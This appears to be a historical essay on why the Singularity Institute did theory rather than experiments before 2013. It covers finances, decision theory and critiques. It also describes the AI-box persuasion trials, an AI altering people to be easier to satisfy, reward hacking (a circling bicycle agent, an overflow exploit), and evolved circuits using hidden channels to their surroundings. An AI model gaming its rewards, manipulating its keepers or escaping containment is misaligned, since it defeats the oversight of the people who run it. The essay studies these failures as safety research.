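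In September 2012, Hibbard admitted in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that his proposal had a serious flaw. The AI would get more reward by changing people so that they were easier to satisfy. He credited a 2005 book by the theorist Marcus Hutter and a 2011 conference paper by Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. He still rejected the argument about smiley faces, which he now considered moot. Yudkowsky had raised a similar objection nine years earlier, in May 2003, on the SL4 mailing list, free of charge and within hours of Hibbard's draft. He had brought up the possibility of drugging people, which is one way to make them easier to satisfy.

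### The monographs

Yudkowsky alone wrote the main texts of the period, and they were informal. Emerson called *Creating Friendly AI*, which includes a 46-page glossary, an "informal precursor" to the theory that the institute wanted. In it, Yudkowsky argues mostly by imagining cases and drawing distinctions, to stop readers from assuming that an AI would be selfish or resentful as a human might be. He also argues that a design must not depend on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because such safeguards fail once the AI improves, and that the designer should assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force.

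To show why an AI could not simply follow a list of orders, Yudkowsky invented a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would share the wish to prevent accidents, find out which side was safer and direct the cars there, even if one of its programmers had got the answer wrong. The example explains clearly what he wanted, but a programmer could not turn it into code, and it contains nothing to prove.

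Yudkowsky wrote "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" in 2002, and it appeared in an academic collection in 2007. In it, he theorizes that intelligence is built in layers, from code through the senses, concepts and thoughts up to deliberation, and considers what would happen if an AI could redesign those layers. According to Emerson, the institute's planned software would use a much more developed version of this theory. The theory is closer to speculative cognitive science than to mathematics, and Yudkowsky reported no program that tested it.

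*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is an essay on what a Friendly AI should try to do. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky extends the idea to humanity, proposing that the AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, as far as those wishes would agree.

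He gives the definition "in poetic terms" and writes that the process that turns a brain into a set of wishes "does . . . something complicated". He introduces three quantities: "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, "muddle" for how much they contradict each other, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain them to the person as they are now. He calls these ad hoc and gives no formulas for them. A strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent, but he gives no way to calculate when.

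"Single-author formalism" therefore does not describe this period, though it may describe some of the papers that followed. The question of why the early field produced theorems applies to later years. Before 2009, the question is why it produced essays, which require neither mathematical training nor a laboratory.

Yudkowsky himself distrusted the habit. Near the start of the 2004 essay he warns readers to "beware of things that are fun to argue". He complains that people discuss what an AI should want because that is the easiest part to discuss, while the technical problem of making it want any particular thing is harder and more urgent. He also writes that more computing power "helps not at all" with Friendly AI and only makes it easier to build a dangerous AI by brute force. If he meant that, the computing equipment a richer institute could have bought would not have helped him.

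### A two-hour test with a $10 stake

In 2002 the community did run an experiment. List members often proposed keeping an AI in a "box", sealed hardware with a text channel as its only link to the world, until they were sure it was safe. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman AI would talk its keeper into letting it out. Others said they could not imagine any words that would persuade them. Yudkowsky (2002) reported in *AI-Box Experiments* that he had tested this twice by playing the AI himself.

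Each trial was a private text chat of at least two hours between Yudkowsky, who played the AI, and a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand to refuse to let the AI out, whatever it said. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March, for $10, and David McFadzean, who had run the Extropians' server in 1996, was the gatekeeper in July, for $20. Yudkowsky owed the money only if the gatekeeper kept him in, and he paid nothing because both let him out.

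After the second trial, Yudkowsky wrote down the protocol he said he had followed in both. He could not bribe the gatekeeper with anything real, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase did not count. The gatekeeper had to keep talking until the time was up but could be as stubborn or illogical as they liked, and settled any dispute about the rules. Neither side could reveal anything except the result.

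One subscriber, Michael Wiik, called the test ridiculous and asked what it would prove if the person playing the AI lied. Yudkowsky answered that people had claimed nothing could persuade them, and the point was to show that they were wrong. Two trials are enough for that purpose, because a single release refutes the claim that release is impossible. If a person can talk someone into releasing the AI in two hours, it is reasonable to suspect that something much cleverer could too.

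The trials could show little beyond that. Two people are too few to estimate how often gatekeepers give in, and Yudkowsky accepted only people who favored boxing an AI and could not imagine being persuaded. The gatekeepers also knew that no real AI would escape. Yudkowsky lost two of three later trials, according to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*. Because he played the AI himself, the results concern how people respond to persuasion, not how an AI program would behave.

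Secrecy weakened the evidence more than the small sample did. Yudkowsky withheld the transcripts to stop readers from seeing the winning argument and deciding that it would not have worked on them. But this also meant that nobody could check how he had won, or tell whether he had exploited a general human weakness or found an argument that worked on one particular futurist. Finney proposed a cheap improvement, which was to let other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand so that everyone could see how firm the person was. Yudkowsky added the suggestion to his page, where he also described the results, fairly, as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

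He was therefore willing to run an experiment when he could think of one that fitted a dispute on the list. This experiment's main faults, the secrecy and the choice of gatekeepers, were his own decisions, and he could have changed them without spending money. More trials, however, would have taken more of his time. He listed several variants, such as a committee of gatekeepers, but told readers that he did not have time for them and that anyone who wanted to try one would have to do so without his help. An assistant could have helped with these trials, so a little money might have produced some data.

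### The 2008 debate

Goertzel had distinguished fast from gradual takeoff, and which to expect was still unsettled in November 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question on Overcoming Bias, the blog they both wrote for. They disagreed about whether one AI, or the small team behind it, could improve so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange of 55 posts, three of them by guests.

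Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to build better tools, and those to build still better ones, until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to use computers to improve its own tools and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If small teams could get far ahead of everyone else this way, Engelbart's should have, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community, and asked why a small team of AIs would be any different.

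Yudkowsky's answer was based on what he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability. A better computer mouse, for example, does not improve Engelbart's brain. Yudkowsky thought that humans had overtaken every other animal because their brains benefited from this kind of feedback and from early advantages building on each other, and that an AI that rewrote itself would have more of both.

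Hanson and Yudkowsky used the method they knew from the mailing lists. When Hanson posted 15 factors that decide how far a winner pulls ahead of its rivals, he left a blank item at the end and asked readers to fill it. Yudkowsky complained in the comments that one sentence misused the word "unfriendly", and Hanson reworded it. Yudkowsky then proposed more factors, and Hanson added many of them. Such useful criticism might have taken months to get from a journal. But their evidence consisted of historical cases, and each man could fit most of the cases to his own theory. They debated the subject again in person in 2011. By then Yudkowsky and others had moved to a new community blog, LessWrong, where they also worked on decision theory.

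### Habit, credentials and money

The institute's founder was already using mailing lists before the institute existed, so its lack of money cannot have created the habit. The lists were free, and people joined them because they liked to argue about the future. Lack of money could still have kept him working this way, since his fellowship paid for his writing and would not have paid for much else.

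Yudkowsky's background is a strong rival explanation to scarce funding. He had no degree or laboratory, could not easily apply for research grants or supervise students, and had no colleagues nearby to ask how he might measure something. People tend to do the kind of work they have practiced, and he had practiced writing long, careful arguments to strangers. He was not entirely shut out of academic publishing, since Bostrom's book included two of his chapters, but those were also essays.

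The cases of Hanson and Hibbard weaken this explanation. Hanson was an associate professor of economics, Hibbard had a scientific post at a large university, and both argued about AI the way Yudkowsky did. Credentials and a salary were evidently not enough to produce experiments. The comparison is imperfect because their universities employed them for other work, and a professor who writes about AI in their spare time has no more of a budget for it than anyone else.

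The institute's lack of skills was partly due to its lack of money. With $300,000 a year, it could have hired somebody with a doctorate and experience of running experiments, but it was appealing for a subsistence salary. However, when Emerson advertised for developers in 2004, he asked for "Singularitarians", so candidates had to share the institute's beliefs as well as have the training. A higher salary would therefore have enlarged the pool less than it would for an ordinary employer. The people he hired would also have joined a project to build a seed AI, under a researcher who thought that computing power was no help with making it Friendly.

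An experimentalist on the staff might have changed Yudkowsky's mind about what was worth doing. Hibbard, who had scientific training, argued with him on and off for three years without converting him to reinforcement learning. But a colleague can have more influence than a critic on a mailing list, particularly if the colleague has already written the program and can show what it does.

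## 2006 to 2012: larger donations and the first formal papers

By 2007 the Singularity Institute could have afforded an experimentalist. Its donations had jumped in 2006, when a few rich people began to give. Reinhart found in the tax returns that three of them gave $323,000 in 2007: $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. In 2000, Yudkowsky had wanted $300,000 to cover two programmers for three years.

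Income kept growing. Amy Willey, the institute's chief operating officer, told Karnofsky that gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794, and ProPublica has the totals from 2010 onward.

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | At least $323,000 | No total; the annual conference cost $101,577 |
| 2008 | No figure | More than income |
| 2009 | $631,794 in gross receipts | Budget of $541,080 |
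| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |

The 2009 figure is receipts before costs, so revenue may have been lower. The 2012 figure includes $332,324 from selling assets, and without those sales the institute took in about $1.3 million.

In 2009 somebody stole $118,803 from the institute, more than it had received in any year from 2002 to 2004. In his May 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky compared the loss with the institute's 2009 budget and called it a major failure of hiring or internal controls. Even so, Reinhart judged 2009 more productive than 2008, with a bigger conference and a new program for visiting fellows. The institute could probably have paid for a small experiment, since it lost that much and still expanded.

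### Conferences, fellows and salaries

Much of the new money went to advocacy. In 2006 the institute, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference. Admission was free for the first two years. Klein (2008) announced the third Summit in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, with 500 places at a theater in San Jose and keynotes by Kurzweil and Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner. The institute began charging that year, and by 2010 the Summit was making a surplus. Program income, which up to 2009 had come entirely from the Summit, reached $282,134 in 2011. The Summit therefore no longer used money that could have gone to research, though it still took up staff time.

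Staff gave Karnofsky a rough breakdown of the other costs in early 2011. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Willey $50,000 and Anna Salamon $36,000. Michael Vassar, who had taken over from Emerson as head of the institute, earned $60,000. The visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month altogether. Peter de Blanc, Steve Rayhawk and Jasen Murray, who ran the program, got $1,500 a month plus room and board.

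In 2002 Yudkowsky had asked for $32,000 a year. He now earned two and a half times that and was turning his blog posts into two popular books on rationality. Salamon and Carl Shulman were looking for academic journals that would publish the institute's ideas. The institute had mostly used the extra money to pay more people to write. It supported de Blanc, who proved theorems, with $1,500 a month and a bedroom, and could have supported a programmer running small experiments on the same terms.

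### The institute pays for code

The institute did pay for software once. Emerson (2008) announced in *February 2008 Update* that the institute was sponsoring OpenCog, an open-source framework on which researchers could build and combine AI programs. It would include a database for storing knowledge, a programming language similar to Lisp, and slots for other people's algorithms. Ben Goertzel, by then the institute's director of research, led the project with David Hart. Programmers Joel Pitt and Gustavo Gama joined them to produce the first release.

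The institute's decision to hire programmers in 2008 is some of the best evidence that a lack of money explains its early focus on theory. In 2004, when the institute was struggling to pay one person, Emerson had written that it would start no project that could endanger humanity until it had a proof of safety. Four years later nobody had produced the proof, but the institute had money, and Emerson hired programmers to help build general AI. The theory-first policy was evidently less strict than it had sounded. Emerson justified the hiring by saying that the early software would "fall extremely short of AGI", so the difficult ethical questions would arise only later.

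Neither Emerson nor Goertzel said how much the institute spent, but it was probably little by the project's standards. While the institute was still paying some of the developers, Goertzel estimated that going at full speed would take at least $1.5 million a year, far more than the institute's whole budget. Google also gave financial support, which, according to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, allowed eleven students to spend the summer of 2008 writing free software for OpenCog.

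Goertzel (2010) wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that the institute's support for OpenCog shrank a great deal when Vassar replaced Emerson, and ended after the institute decided that the project was outside its focus. Goertzel, who remained an adviser and wrote warmly about the institute, did not mention a shortage of money. Money may still have been short, since the institute overspent in 2008 and lost $118,803 to theft the next year. But it also found the money to start housing visiting fellows in 2009, so it seems to have preferred funding fellows to funding programmers.

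The "scary idea" of Goertzel's title is that anyone who builds advanced AI without a proof of its safety will very probably wipe out humanity. Somebody who believes this should not build AI or publish theories of how to build it, and Goertzel wrote that this was why the institute's researchers were doing no practical work on general AI.

Goertzel thought experiments should come before theory. He doubted that anyone could state "friendliness" precisely enough to prove a theorem about it. He wanted researchers to build simple systems such as artificial toddlers and video game characters, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. The underlying disagreement was over whether such systems could suddenly improve themselves out of control. Goertzel thought this very unlikely before an AI had plainly reached the level of a highly intelligent human, so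 he expected a long period in which experiments would be safe. He had been the institute's director of research shortly before he publicly proposed experiments on the ethics of AI systems. Judging by his account, the institute dropped his project because of a disagreement over what to work on.

### The turn to formal work

The institute's remaining research became more mathematical. In early 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that one of their main questions was how to build a program that repeatedly rewrites its own source code while keeping the same goal. Such a program might detect that its way of making decisions led to worse results, and replace it. Its designers would want a decision rule that the program had no reason to replace.

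Philosophers already had a puzzle that exposed the difficulty, called Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes, and the person can take both or only the closed one. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Standard causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. Because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes, the theory recommends taking both. People who follow this advice usually leave with $1,000, while those who take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million.

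Yudkowsky's answer was timeless decision theory, which the institute published in 2010. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were determining the result of its calculation everywhere that calculation is carried out. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect already done the same calculation, so the agent takes only the closed box.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009. A puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted there the same year illustrates what the theory adds. A trustworthy stranger tosses a fair coin and, if it lands tails, asks for $100. If it lands heads, the stranger pays $10,000, but only to somebody who would have paid on tails. A person who has already seen tails only loses $100 by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). An updateless agent picks the best policy in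 advance and sticks to it, so it pays even after seeing tails.

De Blanc's results concern expected utility, which an agent calculates by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose one outcome has a probability of 1/2 and is worth 2 points, the next has a probability of 1/4 and is worth 4, the next 1/8 and 8, and so on forever. Each outcome adds one point, so the total grows without limit.

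In a 2009 paper on universal AI, de Blanc considered an agent that gives some probability to every world that a computer program could describe. Longer programs get lower probabilities, but a slightly longer program can describe an enormously larger number, so the value of outcomes can grow much faster than their probability shrinks. He proved that if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, then under his assumptions the expected utility of every course of action is undefined, so the agent cannot rank its options. A limit on utility avoids this problem. De Blanc admitted that one assumption might not be plausible.

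De Blanc's proof required no equipment, and no experiment could have replaced it, because an experiment cannot add up infinitely many terms. In decision theory, too, running a program on Newcomb's problem would only confirm what anyone can work out on paper. The institute's choice of questions therefore determined its method. A shortage of money could explain the method only if it explained why the institute chose those questions, and by 2009 the institute had enough money to pursue others.

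### Who did the work

Dai and Nesov, who were not employees of the institute, posted their ideas on a public website, as people had on the mailing lists. The institute therefore got much of its best-known decision theory without paying for it. In 2011 its fellows, most of whom worked for room and board, were still trying to formalize and revise Dai's proposal.

Relying on volunteers may also have pushed the institute toward theory, because someone with a full-time job can think about a puzzle in the evening and post an answer the next day. But OpenCog attracted volunteers too, so people were also willing to write code for free as long as somebody organized them.

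Reinhart's list for 2009 has five papers and five talks by the institute's people. The papers give a rough picture of the period when combined with five of the institute's better-known works from other years: Yudkowsky's main chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), his *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), his 2011 paper on complex values, and two 2012 papers by Muehlhauser and colleagues.

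| Method | One author | Two authors | Five authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose argument | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Formal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Empirical | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the period's output was still prose. De Blanc's is the only formal paper in the sample, because much of the mathematical work consisted of blog posts. The sample is small, though, and somebody else might count *Timeless Decision Theory* as formal, since it uses diagrams of cause and effect. Half of the papers had more than one author, whereas Yudkowsky had written almost everything in earlier years. The five-author paper led by Rayhawk was about replacing stories about the future of AI with probability distributions.

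Some of the prose used data that other people had collected. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) combined thought experiments from moral philosophy with published evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. A literature review of this kind costs little more than an essay, so the institute could have afforded one in 2004.

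### The interviews of 2011

When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in early 2011, they estimated that it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. Both estimates were too low for 2010. The staff wanted a small surplus in case they met someone they wanted to hire, but had no immediate plans for more money. They expected to need millions only once they could start building a Friendly AI.

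This answer is not conclusive, because the institute went on to spend $311,000 more in 2011 than in 2010, so it evidently could find uses for additional money. About $119,000 of the increase went to pay. But nobody told Karnofsky that the institute would run experiments on AI if it could afford them, even though he had asked what more money would do.

They did mention one project that needed money and would have included experiments. Vassar wanted to set up a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would make sense of the research on popular but poorly understood subjects such as nutrition. Murray commented on the notes that, as he understood the plan, the group would also do experimental science, employing promising young scientists full-time so that they wouldn't have to teach or apply for grants. In this case a lack of money was holding back empirical work, but the work was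 on subjects such as diet, and staff weren't sure that it would belong to the institute.

In the interview, staff also said that Yudkowsky had dropped Flare, the institute's programming language, after deciding that it was "the wrong problem to be solving". No reason for the 2003 cancellation appears in timelines, and the loss of the Atkinses' support had been an obvious possible cause. The staff were explaining to a possible donor why they had so few achievements, and might have preferred saying that Yudkowsky had changed his mind to admitting that they had run out of money. But they could also have easily used a lack of money as an excuse, and they did not.

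On May 10 Karnofsky spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become a donor to the institute. In the transcript they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn says that the institute seemed to have "enough funding for what they're doing now". He thought the obvious use for more money was to expand the search for answers. He valued tools above raising awareness, giving the example of a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that would shut an AI down if its behavior departed from the norm. Somebody could have tried to build a simple tripwire in 2011, though Tallinn also counted the institute's decision theory as a tool.

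Karnofsky objected that this was like "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn agreed that the timing might not be ideal, but put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where doing nothing is worse than starting too early.

Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He thought a company such as Google or Facebook might soon produce insights that changed how people saw intelligent systems, and he wondered whether the institute's work would still be relevant. He found the distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that his leading guess was that the concepts "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might not be a bomb, or that it might look so different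 that the usual ways of defusing it would set it off.

If Amodei was right, the institute mainly lacked AI systems to learn from, and a larger budget would have produced more theory about concepts that might turn out to be useless. His argument also weakens the case for experiments somewhat, because tests on the software of 2011 could have been just as irrelevant to later systems. But experimenters would have studied real programs and might have noticed sooner when the concepts did not fit.

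### Karnofsky's critique and the reply

A year later Karnofsky published his reasons for not recommending the institute to donors. His main complaint about its method was its plan to make an enormous bet on a complicated theory "with no experimentation to test the theory first". He thought the chance of disaster from switching on an AI would be above 90 percent even if 100 of the most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a proof that it was Friendly. He quoted a comparison that Dai, the inventor of updateless decision theory, had made with cryptography, where experts often prove a system secure and then discover that the proof, or the definition of security behind it, is wrong.

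Karnofsky preferred to develop AI as a "tool", which would display the best option, as Google Maps does with routes. An "agent" would also carry it out. He thought that even a very powerful AI could work as a tool, and that people could then use it to test a set of goals safely before giving them to an agent. These experiments would be possible only after somebody had built the tool, so his plan gave the institute little to test in 2012 beyond the general advice to develop something harmless and useful that outsiders could judge.

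He also noticed that the institute did rather little theory. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts, popular books and training people to think more rationally, and they published few papers for a group of their size. He concluded that donors would help the institute's cause more by withholding money than by giving it. He accepted that it should perhaps have some funding, but was less convinced it should have as much as it did.

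The institute answered that summer with a post by Yudkowsky on tool AI in June and Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) in July. Muehlhauser conceded many of the criticisms of how the institute had run itself. On the shortage of research, he said that until very recently there had been too little money and interest to begin forming a Friendly AI team, which would need at least a few million dollars a year. The institute had therefore concentrated on building a movement that could supply money and people.

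This is the institute's clearest statement that lack of money affected what kind of work it did, though it came from someone raising money, in reply to a person who had told donors to stop giving. It is consistent with the 2011 interview if the institute had enough for its existing work but far too little for the next step, so that another $100,000 would have changed nothing important. But Muehlhauser wanted the millions for a team of exceptional mathematicians, and by his own account that money would have turned a movement-building organization into a mathematical one.

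He and Yudkowsky also defended the method. They replied that a tool AI, a program that only gives advice, can still have hidden dangers, and that finding them takes the same expertise as making an agent safe. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute should test itself against quick, clear results where it could, but pointed out that this is hard when the subject is some 30 years in the future. In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that a sufficiently competent civilization "would be doing AI math before it had the technology for computers". Someone with that view would not have spent a windfall on computers for experiments first.

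The institute was still short of money for ordinary expenses. A reader's friend, who studied accounting, was shocked that no outside accountant audited its books. Muehlhauser answered that the institute was hiring a bookkeeper and needed donations to put its accounts in order and pay for an audit.

### Secrecy

Secrecy could also explain why the institute published no experiments. When Karnofsky suggested in 2011 that it should produce patents or commercial products, staff replied that publishing knowledge useful for building general AI might help the wrong side. He then proposed harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. The staff broadly disagreed, though they said they were still discussing it.

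Some research probably went unpublished, so the lack of published experiments does not prove that nobody ran any. A commenter on Reinhart's article wrote that Yudkowsky's AI research with Marcello Herreshoff was separate from the institute's other activities, and that people criticized Yudkowsky more often for being too secretive about it than too open.

But the institute was not consistently secretive. It sponsored OpenCog, which gave its code away, and Yudkowsky and others discussed decision theory on a public blog. By 2012 Muehlhauser had a different reason for avoiding commercial products: they would distract from the main work. Secrecy also makes sense only for techniques that would help somebody build a more powerful AI. A small demonstration that a learning program had picked up the wrong goal would have revealed very little and helped the institute persuade people that the danger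 was real.

Secrecy may also have reduced the institute's funding. Karnofsky wanted visible achievements before he would recommend the institute, and by choosing secrecy the staff had ruled out some of the most convincing ones.

### What donors wanted

It is unclear whether the largest donors favored theory, which one would expect if donors' tastes decided the method. Thiel gave about $250,000 of the income that staff estimated for the year before the 2011 interview, so his opinion mattered most. Karnofsky had watched him and Kurzweil speak at Singularity Summits and suspected that neither agreed with the institute's specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to rely on openness and strong institutions to keep AI safe. Karnofsky thought they might be giving because of the Summit, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology. He had found no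 public statement from either that would settle the question.

If he was right, the biggest donor did not much care how the institute did its research, and Yudkowsky would have been free to choose theoretical work on his own judgment. Such donors could still have affected the research indirectly, because an institute that depends on people who like conferences has a reason to keep organizing them.

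Other people had opinions about method, and they mostly wanted the institute to build things. Tallinn asked for tools, some of which would have been software. Yudkowsky complained that people used to say they would not support an organization that wrote no code, but that little changed when the institute took on OpenCog. He was describing his critics from memory, and OpenCog may not have impressed them. But if he was right, the institute had paid for software without attracting new donors.

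## Before 2013: what experiments cost and what better-funded researchers did

Goertzel, Tallinn and Karnofsky all wanted the institute to build or test something. A small test in 2005 would not have cost much, because it required only one programmer and one desktop computer. At the rate of Yudkowsky's fellowship, the programmer would have cost $24,000 a year, or $32,000 including rent. A good desktop cost perhaps $2,000, and the Linux operating system and the Python programming language were free. The total would have been about $34,000 for a year, or $18,000 for six months.

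Before 2005 this was a lot of money for the institute. It took in less than $100,000 a year from 2002 to 2004, so a year of experiments would have used more than a third of its income. At the time, it was appealing for money to cover Yudkowsky's living costs. It could still have paid for the six-month version with the $32,450 it had in the bank at the end of 2004. The full year would have taken at most about a quarter of its income in 2005 and about 5 percent in 2009.

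The wage is the least certain number here. If a good programmer had insisted on $75,000, which is closer to what a company would have paid, the total would have been $77,000, over half of the institute's known income for 2005. At that wage, the institute could not have comfortably afforded the experiment until 2007, when three donors gave $323,000. But people who believed in the cause, including Yudkowsky and de Blanc, did accept pay as low as the estimate assumes, though few of them had ever run an experiment.

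Robots and large computers were expensive. In 2010 the company Willow Garage began selling the PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels, for $400,000, more than two-fifths of the institute's income that year. In 2003 Virginia Tech built one of the world's fastest supercomputers out of 1,100 Apple desktops for $5.2 million, more than the institute received in 2010, 2011 and 2012 combined.

| Experiment | What it required | Possible for about $34,000? |
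|---|---|---|
| Train a simulated vehicle with a badly chosen reward | Programmer and desktop | Yes |
| Train a picture classifier on examples that fit two different rules | Programmer, desktop and photographs | Yes |
| Evolve small programs that must pass a test to survive | Programmer and desktop | Yes |
| Evolve real electronic circuits | Custom circuit board and measuring instruments as well | Only with a borrowed laboratory |
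| Test a large research robot | About $400,000, plus staff | No |
| Develop OpenCog at full speed | At least $1.5 million a year | No |

Testing the picture classifier would have settled part of the argument between Yudkowsky and Hibbard over smiley faces, though only for the learning programs of 2005. Somebody could have trained a program on a few hundred photographs, shown it some smiley faces and counted how many it accepted. Repeating this with more varied photographs would have shown whether variety helped.

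### A bicycle that never arrived

Researchers outside the safety field had already published results of this kind. As a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, Jette Randløv used reinforcement learning to teach a program, or "agent", to ride a bicycle without telling it how.

Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle. At each step the agent received five numbers: the angle, speed and acceleration of the bicycle's lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean to one side. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. On average it fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds, but the falls cost nothing because they happened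 in simulation.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and her supervisor, Preben Alstrøm, then gave the agent a harder task, which was to keep its balance while riding to a particular place. Reaching the goal by luck would have taken a very long time, so at first they rewarded the agent whenever it rode toward the goal, but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point, collecting rewards when it rode toward the goal and losing nothing when it rode away. They remarked that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

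Klassen's slides include a simpler version with the arithmetic. An agent moves along a row of positions, losing 1 point per move, and earns 100 points for reaching the end. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for every move toward the end. The agent now gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it gains a point each time it goes forward and back again. If it does this forever, it will earn more than it could by finishing. The designer can fix this by subtracting another 3 points for every backward step. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

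Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) stated this remedy as a theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each situation *s* a number, its potential Φ(*s*), which is higher for situations closer to the goal. The bonus for moving from *s* to a new situation *s′* is γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts a reward for each step of delay. When γ is 1, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which behavior is best, and they traced some well-known "bugs" in earlier work to bonuses of other forms.

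Within a year of seeing a surprising failure in a cheap simulation, researchers had a proof about how to avoid it. They learned what to prove from an experiment, whereas the institute's staff thought of theory as groundwork to finish before building anything.

### A circuit that picked up radio signals

Paul Layzell, a researcher at the University of Sussex, was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. He wanted 25,000 cycles a second without capacitors, the parts that normally set the timing. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a 2002 paper by Jon Bird and Layzell, describes the equipment as ten transistors plugged into a custom board of electronic switches, which a PC could rewire in less than a thousandth of a second. The PC tried a set of random circuits, scored each one and bred the next generation from the best.

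For any circuit above 60 cycles a second, the score was

*a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency over 20 samples and *k* is a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest sampled frequencies, so a steady signal scores higher. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly right. Ten randomly connected transistors hardly ever oscillate, so evolution had nothing to start from in early trials that rewarded only oscillation. Layzell therefore included *a* to give credit for any strong output, even noise.

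Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory, and these signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds of sampling. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. In earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was measuring them with, because it had been their path to ground.

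Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution of this kind can "exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour". They also argued that a simulation could never have produced the radio, because a programmer must decide in advance which parts of the surroundings to include. A $34,000 budget would therefore have paid for the bicycle experiment but not the radio experiment, unless someone had lent the institute a laboratory.

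This result bears on the old argument about keeping an AI in a box, in which people assumed that a text channel would be its only link to the world. Layzell's circuits used a link to their surroundings that their designer did not know existed. The parallel is partial because the circuits only received signals, but the result is better evidence about hardware than Yudkowsky's AI-box conversations could be.

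### Why nobody working on safety used these results

Citing the bicycle experiment required no funding. It had been published in 1998, but when Yudkowsky wanted an example of a program learning the wrong thing, he chose the possibly apocryphal tank detector. The oscillator circuit experiment was not obscure either, since Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) covered it for general readers.

Part of the reason is how the researchers presented such results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected first-hand accounts of evolving programs that surprised the people running them. In 1994, for example, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on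 a carrier. The software produced a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, so it received a perfect score for braking gently.

According to Lehman and colleagues, most such cases never reached print. Researchers saw them as annoying bugs, fixed them and returned to their intended work, though the stories survived as jokes at conferences. Those who did publish were interested in something else. Bird and Layzell wrote about the radio as a new kind of sensor, comparing it to the evolution of the ear. Ng and colleagues wanted programs to learn faster. Their third author, Stuart Russell, later became one of the best-known academics warning about AI with the wrong goals, but in 1999 he and his coauthors treated the circling bicycle as a technical problem to solve.

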